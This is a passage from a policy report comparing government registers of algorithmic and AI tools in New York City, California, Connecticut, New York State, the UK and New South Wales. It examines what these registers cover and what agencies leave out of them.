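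Das and colleagues therefore had to match entries by title, description and bureau, and they reviewed the less certain matches by hand. They accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, but rejected a match between a climate change assessment tool and an asset assessment tool at Homeland Security. They linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025, or 62% of the 2024 list. The other 801 uses may have ended, or agencies may have renamed, merged or dropped the entries. The FBI's use of Amazon's image-recognition software, for instance, appeared in the Justice Department's 2023 inventory but not in the next one, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*.

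Matching also revealed information that had disappeared from entries. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' diagnoses, medications and social circumstances, and that its model included race and sex. In 2025 the department left those fields blank. The new entry does not indicate that the system had changed, and someone who read only the latest file would not know that the department had previously filled in those fields.

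Publishing the identifiers would fix part of this with almost no extra work, since agencies already have to assign them. OMB could require this in its instructions for the 2026 inventory, which it does not appear to have published. It may have circulated them privately, as it did in June 2025 with the first version of that year's instructions, which became public when FedScoop obtained a copy.

### AI use that leaves no record

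An employee's use of a chatbot may also leave nothing for an auditor to examine later. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which sets the rules for keeping federal records, sent agencies new guidance on AI with its *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026). Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A question or answer may become one if officials rely on it in a decision, circulate it, use it for official business or save it in an agency system.

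The guidance gives the example of an employee who asks an AI platform about possible topics for a paper, then changes direction and never uses the answers. Her questions are probably not records, even if she has kept a log of them for her own convenience. Rough notes on paper are treated similarly, and keeping every abandoned query from millions of users would serve little purpose.

Records are harder to identify when a chatbot informs a decision about a person. Suppose a benefits officer pastes two conflicting statements into a chatbot, asks which is more credible, and reads the answer before writing a decision. If the officer relied on the answer, it should probably count as a record. But the officer may be the only person who knows, and may not be sure how much the answer mattered. Even when a draft or summary qualifies as a record, the agency can sometimes destroy it as soon as the final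 document is complete.

The guidance covers only record-keeping and does not change what agencies must put in their inventories. An agency meets its duty to report ordinary uses of AI for summarising by ticking a box on a checklist. If a claimant later asks whether a chatbot summarised their file, the checklist will not show this, and the agency may not have been required to keep any record that would.

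## Reporting laws in New York City and US states, 2020 to 2026

New York City's task force broke up in 2019 without producing a list. For 2020, city agencies reported 23 algorithmic tools under the algorithms officer's new reporting scheme, and the city published 16 of them. These figures come from an audit by New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, as described in City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). The city left out tools that the probation department had reported, and city officials told the auditors that they did not have to disclose those tools.

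For 2021, the city asked agencies to report only "high-priority" tools, meaning those that used AI or handled personal information. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, 11 of 44 agencies and offices reported 21 tools. Some entries were informative. For example, the education department explained step by step how it matches pupils to schools, and the correction department reported a program that scores how likely each detainee is to be violent, which helps staff decide where to house people.

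Mayor Eric Adams abolished the officer's post in 2022 and gave its work to a new Office of Technology and Innovation. During the 25 months that de Blasio's executive order was in force, officials set up the reporting scheme but wrote no policies on fair use and had no procedure for complaints. The yearly report continued after the post was abolished because Local Law 35, which the council passed in 2021, requires one.

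### Three tests for a tool

Under Local Law 35, agencies report a tool only if it passes three tests, which the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) sets out:

- **Data analysis:** it uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method.
- **Decisions:** it makes decisions about policies and how to implement them, or helps officials make them.
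- **Public impact:** those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

The children's services agency has reported a tool it has used since May 2018. Ten days into an investigation, a machine-learning model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The tool then ranks the investigation by the estimate for the child most at risk. The agency's quality reviewers can check only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and they check the highest-ranked ones.

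The model clearly passes the data analysis test, and it passes the decision test because it selects cases for review. Its public impact is less obvious, since neither reviewers nor caseworkers see the scores and the agency does not use them to choose services for a family. But when reviewers find a gap in an investigation, they make sure the field office addresses it, which could protect a child.

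The education department did not report Teach to One 360, which uses AI to write personalised lesson plans for pupils. The tool passes the data analysis test, and what a school teaches a child surely affects that child's interests. The department's best argument would be that choosing a pupil's next lesson is teaching, not a policy decision. That reading is defensible, but the department had been less strict in its report for 2021, which included a weighted average of classroom observation scores used to rate teachers. That average is simple arithmetic and might well fail the data analysis test.

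### What the yearly counts measure

| Year covered | Agencies with tools | Tools published |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 16 |
| 2021 | 11 | 21 |
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

The report for 2025 came out in March 2026. The city's use of algorithms probably grew over these years, but so did the effort to find them. In October 2024 Alex Foard of the technology office told the city council that 45 agencies had taken part the year before and that the office had just invited 24 more, including the council (citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*). Participation rose to 56 agencies for 2024 and 58 for 2025, though the council is not among them.

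The office also widened its guidance. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), tools that create or edit information for the public now count as having a material impact. The Commission on Racial Equity therefore reported Adobe Express, which it uses to make pictures for social media.

The health department reported one tool for 2021 and 16 for 2024, including one it had used since June 2003 to find duplicate immunisation and lead-testing records. That tool handles names and dates of birth, so the 2021 restriction to high-priority tools does not explain why it was missing from that year's report.

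The city also names the agencies that report nothing, 39 of them for 2025. This is useful because it gives outsiders a specific answer to challenge. The buildings department is a good candidate for such a challenge. It told the comptroller's auditors that it used no AI, but it allows the inspectors it approves to use AI when they examine building facades. It did not consider itself responsible for overseeing that use, and it kept no record of which tools the inspectors had.

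### The comptroller's audits of the city

DiNapoli's 2023 audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and looked closely at the police, education, buildings and children's services agencies. None had a formal policy for tracking what its tools were meant to do or their results, and only children's services kept detailed records. The police cited a federal evaluation of their facial recognition software, but the auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed it or decided how accurate the software needed to be.

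At the October 2024 hearing, Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, asked why the city's reports for 2022 and 2023 had left out three education tools that the audit had found: Teach to One 360, Feedback Studio and TeachFX. Foard replied that agencies were responsible for identifying their own tools and that a tool had to pass all three tests, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and agency reports*. He did not know how the education department had reached its decision, so the office that ran the list could not tell the council whether leaving out Teach to One 360 was a mistake, more than a year after the audit named it.

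The comptroller's follow-up audit came out on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reported that the technology office had carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations only in part. As of April 2026, the office had no finished requirements for approving AI tools, checking the quality of their data or monitoring them for accuracy and bias. DiNapoli said that the city still had no complete inventory and no formal process for public complaints (City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026)). The city had made some progress, such as forming a steering committee and starting to develop a risk assessment process, but agencies could treat the assessments as voluntary.

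The council had already passed another set of rules by then. It unanimously approved the GUARD Act in November 2025, a package of bills that City & State (2025) called at least the city's third attempt in six years. The package creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, hear from the public and, according to the New York City Council (2025), take corrective action, which de Blasio's officer had no power to do. Gutiérrez, who sponsored two of the bills, expects the new office to take over the Local Law 35 reports, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025).

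The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. That summer, City Hall said work was moving ahead and the budget included six positions. Six people assessing the 86 tools already reported would have about 14 each, not counting new ones. The office must also publish a list of AI systems, but only those it has assessed before deployment, so the list can include only as many systems as the staff are able to assess.

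### California's answer of none

California's legislature asked for a narrower list. Assembly Bill 302, signed in October 2023, requires the California Department of Technology to inventory the "high-risk" automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use, and to report to the legislature every year until 2029. In its first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department said that it had asked 204 agencies and that none of the 198 that responded had reported a high-risk system.

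The law counts a system as high-risk if it makes, or helps make, decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", "including" decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. A lawyer would normally read that list as examples. But an agency that treated it as complete could conclude that a system for screening unemployment claims fell outside the definition, because the list does not mention benefits.

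That might explain the answer from the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. At the end of 2020 it paused payments to 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters scored their claims for fraud. After the report appeared, the news organisation CalMatters (2025) pointed out that about 600,000 of those claims had later proved legitimate. The department would not say whether it still used the software.

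The prison system's answer does not fit any reading of the definition. The prison system uses COMPAS, a scoring program whose critics helped inspire New York's first bill, and the list explicitly includes criminal justice.

The better explanation is that nobody checked what agencies reported. Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that each agency had to decide for itself what the law covered. He said his department knew only what agencies chose to report, and that even a contract would not show whether an agency was using a system. The researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson write in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026) that when they requested the data behind the report, they received one spreadsheet with "no" beside every agency.

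CalMatters also found that legislative staff had recently put the cost of assessing the state's high-stakes algorithms at hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. The estimates were for a separate bill with a similar definition. Porat could not fully explain the contradiction, but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems.

### From none to six

The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), appeared in June 2026 and lists six systems in use. Three belong to the prison system, including COMPAS. Two are at California State University, where they flag essays that AI may have written and possible cheating in exams. The last is the Thomson Reuters fraud software. The report also lists a system in development, which checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and an abandoned trial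 of a chatbot for screening job applicants.

Some entries are very useful. One describes a prison program that scores people from 1 to 5 on their risk of a new felony arrest after release, using age, gender and criminal record. Anyone who scores 5 is barred from the state's community re-entry programs and faces the strictest parole supervision. The prison system cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. The entry for the university's AI-writing detector states that outside studies have found false positives, especially for people who are not native speakers of English. The fraud software's entry is weaker because it gives no error rate and does not mention the 2020 payment freeze.

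The technology department attributes the longer list to a more thorough review that included meetings with agencies, Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. But the department says it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Such interviews are unlikely to find systems at agencies that answered "no", although they can remove entries that do not belong. Six agencies withdrew their entries, which covered seven systems, and the department agreed each time. It had also let agencies add systems after the deadline. CalMatters' reporting may have prompted some of the new answers, though neither the department nor the agencies have said so.

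Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. One was a camera system whose automated features were switched off, and two were for transport research. The Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is a harder case. The law's definition covers data analytics and statistical modelling, but the department decided that its processes only compiled data, which the law excludes. The published explanation is too short for outsiders to judge whether that was correct.

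Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that are still missing. One is an assessment system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the risks of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people on low incomes. The case for listing the second looks strong because health care is one of the law's six named areas. The researchers conclude that such transparency laws entrench the systems they cover, and that legislators should go beyond disclosure. The California record gives them good reason to doubt unchecked self-reporting, but it is weaker evidence against disclosure itself, because people can now learn from the prison entries how a score affects them and where to appeal.

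### Connecticut's longer list

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 23-16* (2023) requires the state's Department of Administrative Services to inventory "all systems that employ artificial intelligence" in any state agency, so the state doesn't have to decide which systems are high-risk. The first inventory was due by the end of 2023, with another every year after that.

An agency can therefore leave a system off the inventory only by arguing that it is not AI. Each entry must then show the system's importance by stating whether it made a decision independently, informed one or materially supported one. The entry must also state whether anyone assessed the system's impact before use. ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy Act* contains these requirements and a duty to post the inventory on the state's open data portal. Since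 February 2024 the department has also had to assess the systems continually for unlawful discrimination.

Suppose a California agency uses a program to rank applicants for a rehabilitation course. If staff decide that the ranking is too minor to be high-risk, the program is not listed. A Connecticut agency would have to list the same program and answer the question about decisions, and a reader could disagree with its answer.

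Connecticut published its *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory* and updated it in December 2025, though regular publication does not prove that the list is complete. The fiscal note on the bill suggests that officials knew little at the start. Analysts predicted that the inventory would cost the department nothing for two years "due to a lack of systems using artificial intelligence" (Connecticut General Assembly (2023)), which assumed the answer that the inventory was supposed to provide.

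### New York State's first inventory

New York State began later. In April 2025 DiNapoli published an audit of AI at four state bodies, which cover ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. He found the state's central guidance "inadequate", according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. Agencies were already using AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls (Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025)). *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reported that they relied on a brief state policy with no means of enforcement, and that the state had no inventory of AI systems.

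A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in late 2024 requires New York State's Office of Information Technology Services to publish a list every 30 December of AI that may "directly impact the public" (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Inventory*, 2025). The list covers any system that would control or meaningfully influence activities affecting people's safety, welfare or rights, but not basic calculations or programs that follow fixed if-then rules. The office can demand information from any agency, a power that New York City's task force never had, but it can also withhold details for security and other legal reasons.

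The auditors had predicted that the inventory would miss some uses. Published on 30 December 2025, it listed 19 programs from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, compared the inventory with contracts and public announcements and found several gaps. The motor vehicles department had listed two tools, for checking documents and translating forms, but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The inventory also omitted the chatbots that seven county social services departments use to handle calls. One of the counties said it had not taken part but would in the next round.

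Dru Rai, the office's director, told a budget hearing that he would guess the list was "smaller than it should be", perhaps because agencies had withheld tools for safety or privacy. The office has not published the number of withheld tools. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the facial recognition system was withheld or left out by mistake.

The office says it has since given agencies more training and documentation. But its June 2026 policy dropped a requirement that certain agencies, including the labour department, assess AI risks jointly with the office. Agencies now make those assessments largely on their own.

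### What made a list usable

| Government | What belongs on the list | Responsible office | Latest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Tools that pass three tests | Office of Technology and Innovation | 86 tools |
| California | High-risk decision systems | Department of Technology | 8 systems, 6 in use |
| Connecticut | All AI systems | Department of Administrative Services | Updated December 2025 |
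| New York State | AI that may directly affect the public | Office of Information Technology Services | 19 programs |

All four laws make a named office responsible and set a yearly deadline. These requirements seem to do more to keep the reports coming than to make them accurate. New York City kept reporting after its algorithms officer position ended and through two changes of mayor. California had both requirements in place when it gave the implausible answer that it had no systems to report, but it then had to answer the same question again.

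The definition of a reportable system matters more. Laws that make agencies judge a system's importance before listing it let them easily leave systems out, and agencies rarely have to explain why. Connecticut's approach removes much of that discretion. Its drawback is that it lets in trivial entries, though even under the narrower New York laws, agencies listed Google Translate and software for social media pictures. Missing entries are a bigger problem, since readers can easily skip trivial ones.

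There is little evidence on funding. Connecticut published a list without budgeting extra money for it, so collecting answers can be cheap. Checking the answers costs more, and none of the four governments has shown that it pays for enough staff to do so.

Outside auditors and journalists found the clearest omissions. Auditors found that New York City had left out the education tools, and journalists found that California had left out COMPAS and New York State had left out the facial recognition. DiNapoli could not compel the city to act on his findings, and three years later it had only partly done so. But the state could catch some omissions itself. New York's homeland security department listed Dataminr, an AI program that monitors threats, but the State Police, who also use it, did not appear in the inventory at all. Zou found their use of it in the state's contract records, which the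 office that compiles the inventory could search before it publishes the next one.

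## The United Kingdom's transparency records, 2021 to 2026

British departments describe their algorithmic tools one at a time, in separate public records, instead of sending a central office a yearly list. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets the questions each record must answer. The Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office, introduced the standard on the Data in government blog on 29 November 2021. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists a 2020 grading algorithm among the controversies behind the standard. The algorithm estimated grades for pupils who could not sit exams because of the pandemic, and it unfairly favoured those at private schools.

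Each record has two tiers. The first briefly describes what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. The second covers technical details, data, purchasing, risks and how the organisation limits them, as the official in charge explained in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*. This division suits the findings of BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study that informed the standard. Members of the public who took part wanted all the information to be available somewhere, but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them.

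### Which tools need a record

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for a tool in pilot or live use if it either has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interacts directly with the public. The first condition can cover a tool that only scores or sorts cases for an official, and the second covers a chatbot on a government website even if it isn't used to make decisions.

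Purpose matters more than technique, as Meredith Whittaker had argued in New York. Archivists can use a program that turns handwriting into text on old documents without a record, but the same program needs one if it reads application forms, because people whose handwriting it misreads could lose out.

Other boundaries are less convincing. The policy excludes, for example, a program that cleans up a database by deciding whether two records belong to the same person. But a wrong match could attach one person's history to another's file, and Dutch auditors thought a similar program for migrants important enough to inspect. The policy also defines a tool as something that uses "complex algorithms", without saying how complex, so Robodebt's simple averaging might not have counted.

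The standard has no risk levels, so departments cannot benefit from choosing a lower one, as they might in Canada or the Netherlands. They can still avoid publishing a record by arguing that a tool's influence is not significant.

The duty covers all government departments and arm's-length bodies that serve the public or routinely deal with it. Arm's-length bodies are public organisations that work at some distance from ministers, such as the prison and probation service. Local councils can volunteer records. The duty does not cover organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies.

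A department decides what to withhold by imagining a freedom-of-information request for the complete record. It publishes whatever it would release in response, and removes any details it would black out or describes them more broadly. The vehicle standards agency, for instance, uses a tool that rates garages to choose which to visit for possible breaches of the rules on roadworthiness tests. It could publish the general types of data behind the ratings without telling garages how to improve their scores.

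If the department would refuse to confirm that a tool exists, it publishes nothing about it. The government expects this to be unusual. Unlike the US instructions for 2024, the policy does not require departments to publish overall figures on what they have withheld, so outsiders can't check whether it is.

The policy is stricter about the exemption for commercial secrets. It warns departments that applying this exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of the standard, and asks them to tell suppliers in the invitation to tender how much openness to expect.

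### From a tool to a published record

A department starts with a mapping exercise, searching for its tools and checking each against the scope rules. The team responsible for an in-scope tool then fills in a template, and central staff review the draft. Once the team has dealt with any sensitive details, the record goes into a searchable collection on GOV.UK, the government's website. If the department later retires the tool, the team must update the record.

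In March 2024 the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) offered teams places in "cohorts", groups that would write their records at the same time and publish them together after about nine weeks. Unlike a template alone, a cohort gave teams a deadline and someone to ask for help.

### What a record can tell the people affected

The Department for Business and Trade has published a record about a tool that predicts which companies are likely to export goods. Officials use the predictions to decide which companies to offer help to. Before they had the tool, they searched by hand through data on more than five million registered companies, according to *DSIT reveals records on how AI helps government* in the British trade magazine Government Technology.

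Suppose the owner of a small bicycle-parts firm never hears from the department, while a competitor gets a call. The owner can learn from the record that a prediction may have played a part, what the tool predicts, and that officials make the final choice. The second tier should add the kinds of data the tool uses and the risks the department sees in using it. The owner could then ask the department a sensible question, or check that the firm's public filings are up to date.

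But the owner can't learn how the tool rated the firm, whether an official ever saw the rating, or why the competitor ranked higher. The standard deliberately collects information about tools, not individual cases. Little is at stake for this firm, which missed an offer of help, but the same limit would matter far more to a detainee whose risk score affects how staff treat them. The policy gives such a tool as an example of one that needs a record.

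Since 5 February 2026, British data protection law has given people more specific rights over some decisions. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these rights cover significant decisions that a computer makes alone using personal data. The person can receive information about the decision, respond to it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

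The public records mostly describe decisions of the second kind. Computer Weekly reported that, in the records departments published in December 2024, trained staff remained responsible for the final decision wherever civil servants used a tool to decide faster. This is a safeguard, but it also means the people affected usually do not get the new rights. They can still use general data protection law to ask for the personal data an authority holds about them, and they can at least learn from a record which tool to ask about.

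### Few records, then a public rebuke

The pilots produced records for two very different tools. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) announced both records on 1 June 2022 in *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard* (2022). One was for QCovid, which predicted individual patients' risk from coronavirus and helped decide whom to add to the list of people who should shield at home. The other was for a tool that recommends related pages to people browsing GOV.UK.

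Few others followed while the scheme was voluntary. After the government published its plans for AI regulation in March 2023, a member of the House of Lords asked whether transparency should become a legal duty. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers, the government replied that the standard was still evolving.

On 6 February 2024 the government announced that all its departments would have to use the standard. *How is AI being used in UK government*, a review by the law firm Burges Salmon, counts only two new records in 2024 before the Guardian reported on the scheme that November. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, admitted to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent". His department said more records would appear shortly, and it published a batch in December.

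The departments had a partial excuse, because the government did not publish the detailed rules on scope and exemptions until 17 December 2024, more than ten months after the announcement. But even without those rules, it was clear that a tool for scoring benefit claims would be in scope.

PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported ten more records on 28 January 2025, including one from Sutton Council about a tool that analyses sensor data. Two days later MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, questioned senior officials. The transcript, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), shows the MP Luke Charters contrasting the 33 records then available with hundreds of government AI contracts. Sarah Munby, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, agreed that more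 were needed. She said about 20 would follow in February, and that the scheme had not been mandatory for long.

The large gap between 33 records and hundreds of contracts does not measure compliance, because many contracts may be for internal tools that need no record, and departments build some tools themselves. Charters' question about a single tool was more revealing. He asked whether AI had access to the sensitive health information in benefit claimants' letters. Munby thought Charters meant the welfare department's "white mail" system and confirmed that it had no record, though one was coming. The policy's examples of tools within scope include one that summarises text from the public for officials who make decisions, so the department would have had trouble arguing that such a system was out of scope.

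In its report of 26 March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It asked the science department to write within six months about how well departments were complying and what it would do about the gaps. The government accepted this recommendation in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), published in June, but gave itself until January 2026.

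### How fast the collection grew

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| About May 2024 | 6 |
| Late January 2025 | 33 |
| Early April 2025 | 55 |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | More than 70 |
| April 2026 | 125 |

Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records, 53 of which the team behind the standard had added in the previous 12 months. The first figure is the difference between these two numbers. The April 2025 figure comes from Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil why transparency matters in government AI* (2025), and the July figure from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The last figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*.

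Another minister, Ian Murray, told parliament on 28 November 2025 that the government had published "over 36" records (Parallel Parliament), about half the July total. The collection had almost certainly not shrunk that much. In May the Government Digital Service had mentioned 26 recent records from central government and ten from councils and devolved administrations, which add up to 36. Murray's figure may therefore be an old count of recent additions, mistaken for the total.

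The totals count every tool equally, though some matter far more than others. By May 2025 the collection included the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer and a Camden Council tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on their rent. Tenants have much more reason to want a record than people who read weather forecasts do.

Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated analysis probably made after April 2026, found 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. The science and welfare departments had the most, with six each, followed by the Money and Pensions Service, which gives financial guidance, with five. Neither the Home Office nor the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, was among the six organisations with the most records. They may use few tools that qualify, but both make decisions about very large numbers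 of people, so they are obvious places to look for missing records.

### What changed the pace

The collection gained about six records in its first two and a half years, 53 in the following year, and 66 in the 11 months after that. Making the standard mandatory helped, but it was not enough by itself. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use it, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records.

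Her team worked in phases, covering 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority first, and then the remaining departments and the arm's-length bodies. Central staff asked each organisation to map its tools and worked with its chief data officer to complete the records. Two offices had split responsibility for the standard until early 2025, when the government merged their teams into an enlarged Government Digital Service. That May, the team simplified the template and made it easier to use for ready-made products and large language models.

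Public criticism probably helped, but it can't explain the whole change. If a typical record took about nine weeks to prepare, as the cohorts' timetable suggests, work on most of the December 2024 batch must have started before the Guardian's article appeared in November. The criticism may have done more to keep ministers interested the following year, when the committee wanted a written account of progress.

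The government also began to use its control over spending to get records published. Murray said in February 2026 that the standard is a policy requirement and not a law, but that a team seeking money for an in-scope tool must first promise to publish a record (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). New York City's algorithms officer never had comparable power over agencies. But according to HM Treasury, the check applies to digital spending above set thresholds. It may therefore miss cheap tools and older ones that need no new money. Because teams make the promise before the tool exists, someone must also check later that they kept it.

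### A target that departments could meet without finding everything

In its June 2025 reply to the committee, the government said it aimed to publish records by the end of the year for all in-scope tools that departments had identified by March. The Government Digital Service lists this as done in December 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* also reports that the government met the aim.

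The target counted only the tools that departments knew about by March 2025. Suppose a department had found ten tools by then but overlooked two, and introduced four more before December. It would meet the target by publishing ten records, even though six of its 16 tools had none. The target also gave departments no reason to keep searching after March, since finding another tool would only have added work.

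The target also left out arm's-length bodies, many of which deal with the public every day. A prison service tool that scored detainees would not have counted towards the target, even though the scope policy requires a record for it. Some arm's-length bodies had already published records, either voluntarily or under the wider mandate. In July 2025 the Government Digital Service began offering public bodies help with mapping their tools.

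A fixed list is still a reasonable way to clear a backlog, because officials can name each missing record and ask for it. But it is a mistake to treat the finished list as complete. The Government Digital Service describes the result as "a full picture of how data and algorithms are used" in central government services. Yet two months after the deadline, Murray told parliament that no single mandatory reporting system counted every AI tool in use across departments. When another MP asked that month whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray pointed to the standard (Parallel Parliament), which was never meant to cover tools used only for internal work.

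### Do the records build trust?

The government has justified the standard largely as a way to earn public trust, and in March 2026 the Government Digital Service completed an evaluation of whether it does. In a brief account, the service says staff analysed published records to determine how well they increase people's understanding of the government's algorithms and trust in them. It says the analysis "provided insights" for future work on transparency, but gives no results.

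The method it describes could show whether records are complete and clearly written, but it would need evidence from readers to show what they understood or how they felt afterwards. A better test would be to give some people a record and others only the usual information about a service, then ask both groups how the tool works, how they could challenge a decision and whether they trust the tool. Trust should not be the only measure, because an accurate record of a badly designed tool ought to reduce it.

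BritainThinks had already concluded that publishing this information could slightly increase understanding and trust, but that few people take much interest in the subject. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, a group that campaigns on how organisations use data, told the Open Government Partnership that the standard was not enough to earn trust. He thought the records' main readers would be civil society groups, who could explain them to everyone else.

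Those readers depend on departments to publish the records that matter. In 2025, *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, noted that many high-risk systems identified by British civil society groups were still missing from the official collection. The groups had built their own list from information requests.

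## Counts made by ombudsmen, researchers and volunteers, 2018 to 2026

Measuring a register's coverage requires searching for systems independently and comparing the results with the register. The British civil society groups that found gaps in the official collection did this, as did an ombudsman in Australia, academics in Canada and volunteers in France.

Each way of searching tends to miss different systems:

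| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Systems with no public trace | Agencies that don't reply, and tools that officials don't regard as automated decisions |
| Compulsory survey | The same, even at reluctant agencies | Systems unknown to whoever fills in the form |
| Information requests | Internal documents about a system | Systems nobody knows to ask about, and exempt police or security work |
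| Procurement records | Suppliers, prices and dates | Software written in-house, and features inside larger contracts |
| Agency websites and reports | Systems an agency wants to publicise | Routine, old or sensitive systems |
| Press reports | Systems with visible victims or critics | Programs that have attracted no attention |
| Court files | Details disclosed under legal pressure | Systems nobody has sued over |

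The Hague judges' description of SyRI, for example, exists only because someone took the Dutch state to court.

### The New South Wales map

The revenue office of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, used a computer system to issue garnishee orders, which take money that people owe the state out of their bank accounts. The state ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, obtained legal advice that the way the office ran the system from 2016 to 2019 was unlawful, because no authorised person had gone through the reasoning needed to issue an order. After publishing this in 2021, the ombudsman commissioned the research centre ADM+S to find out what other systems the state's agencies and councils were using.

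For *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (2024), Weatherall, Henman and colleagues surveyed these bodies during 2023. The survey covered any system that fully or partly automated decisions affecting people in the state, whether or not it used AI. It excluded clinical systems and purely internal business processes.

| | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 206 | 128 |
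| Replied | 77 (37%) | 35 (27%) |
| Had or planned such systems | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported to the researchers | 136 | 77 |
| Systems on the ombudsman's final list | 198 | 77 |

The last row comes from the NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024). During the survey, the ombudsman's office avoided putting pressure on agencies, partly to respect the rules of university research. Once the survey was over, it found "significant and obvious gaps", including major departments that had not replied. It sent every department the list of its reported systems, said that it intended to publish the list, and asked what was missing. All of them answered, and the number of state systems rose by 62, or 46%. (The ombudsman's report puts the number of added systems at 77. Departments also said they had dropped some plans, which may explain the difference.)

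The ombudsman used no legal powers at either stage. A letter from an official with authority and the prospect of publication were enough to reveal almost 50% more systems. But the councils received no such letter, and their 77 systems come from only 14 of the 128 councils in the state.

Some entries are probably missing because of confusion. Few departments had a single unit that knew about all their systems. Many officials told the researchers that they ran "workflow" or "digital" systems, and some thought that a system counted only if it replaced a human decision-maker. Other officials were reluctant to disclose their systems. According to the NSW Ombudsman, some suggested that publishing even a system's name could create a security risk, and some said informally that disclosure might bring unwanted scrutiny or calls to stop using the system, though no department head gave that reason.

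The final list of 275 also includes systems that nobody was using yet. Of the 136 state systems in the original survey, 89 were in use and 45 were pilots, in development or planned.

Weatherall and colleagues sent a longer questionnaire to learn what some of these systems did, and received answers on 26. Fifteen contributed to an administrative decision, and seven of those were at least a main input. Only one made the decision alone. The other 11 played no part in administrative decisions, though they could still affect people.

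Lawyers were on the design team for nine of the 22 systems for which the researchers had a clear answer. Before putting a system into use, 11 respondents had taken internal legal advice and two had taken outside advice. The ombudsman's summary says that less than half of the reported systems had any legal input at the design stage. This overstates the evidence, because it rests on 22 of the 213 systems and a lawyer can give advice without joining the design team. Even so, it is worrying that so many teams had no lawyer when the state had already run one unlawful system and the country had just been through Robodebt.

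### The same government, searched twice

The researchers also searched agencies' websites, annual reports and purchasing records for terms such as "algorithm", "machine learning" and "decision support". They found 977 possible uses of automation and judged 530 of them highly relevant. Purchasing records yielded only 31 possible uses, ten of them highly relevant. Most of the irrelevant ones were medical systems outside the study's scope.

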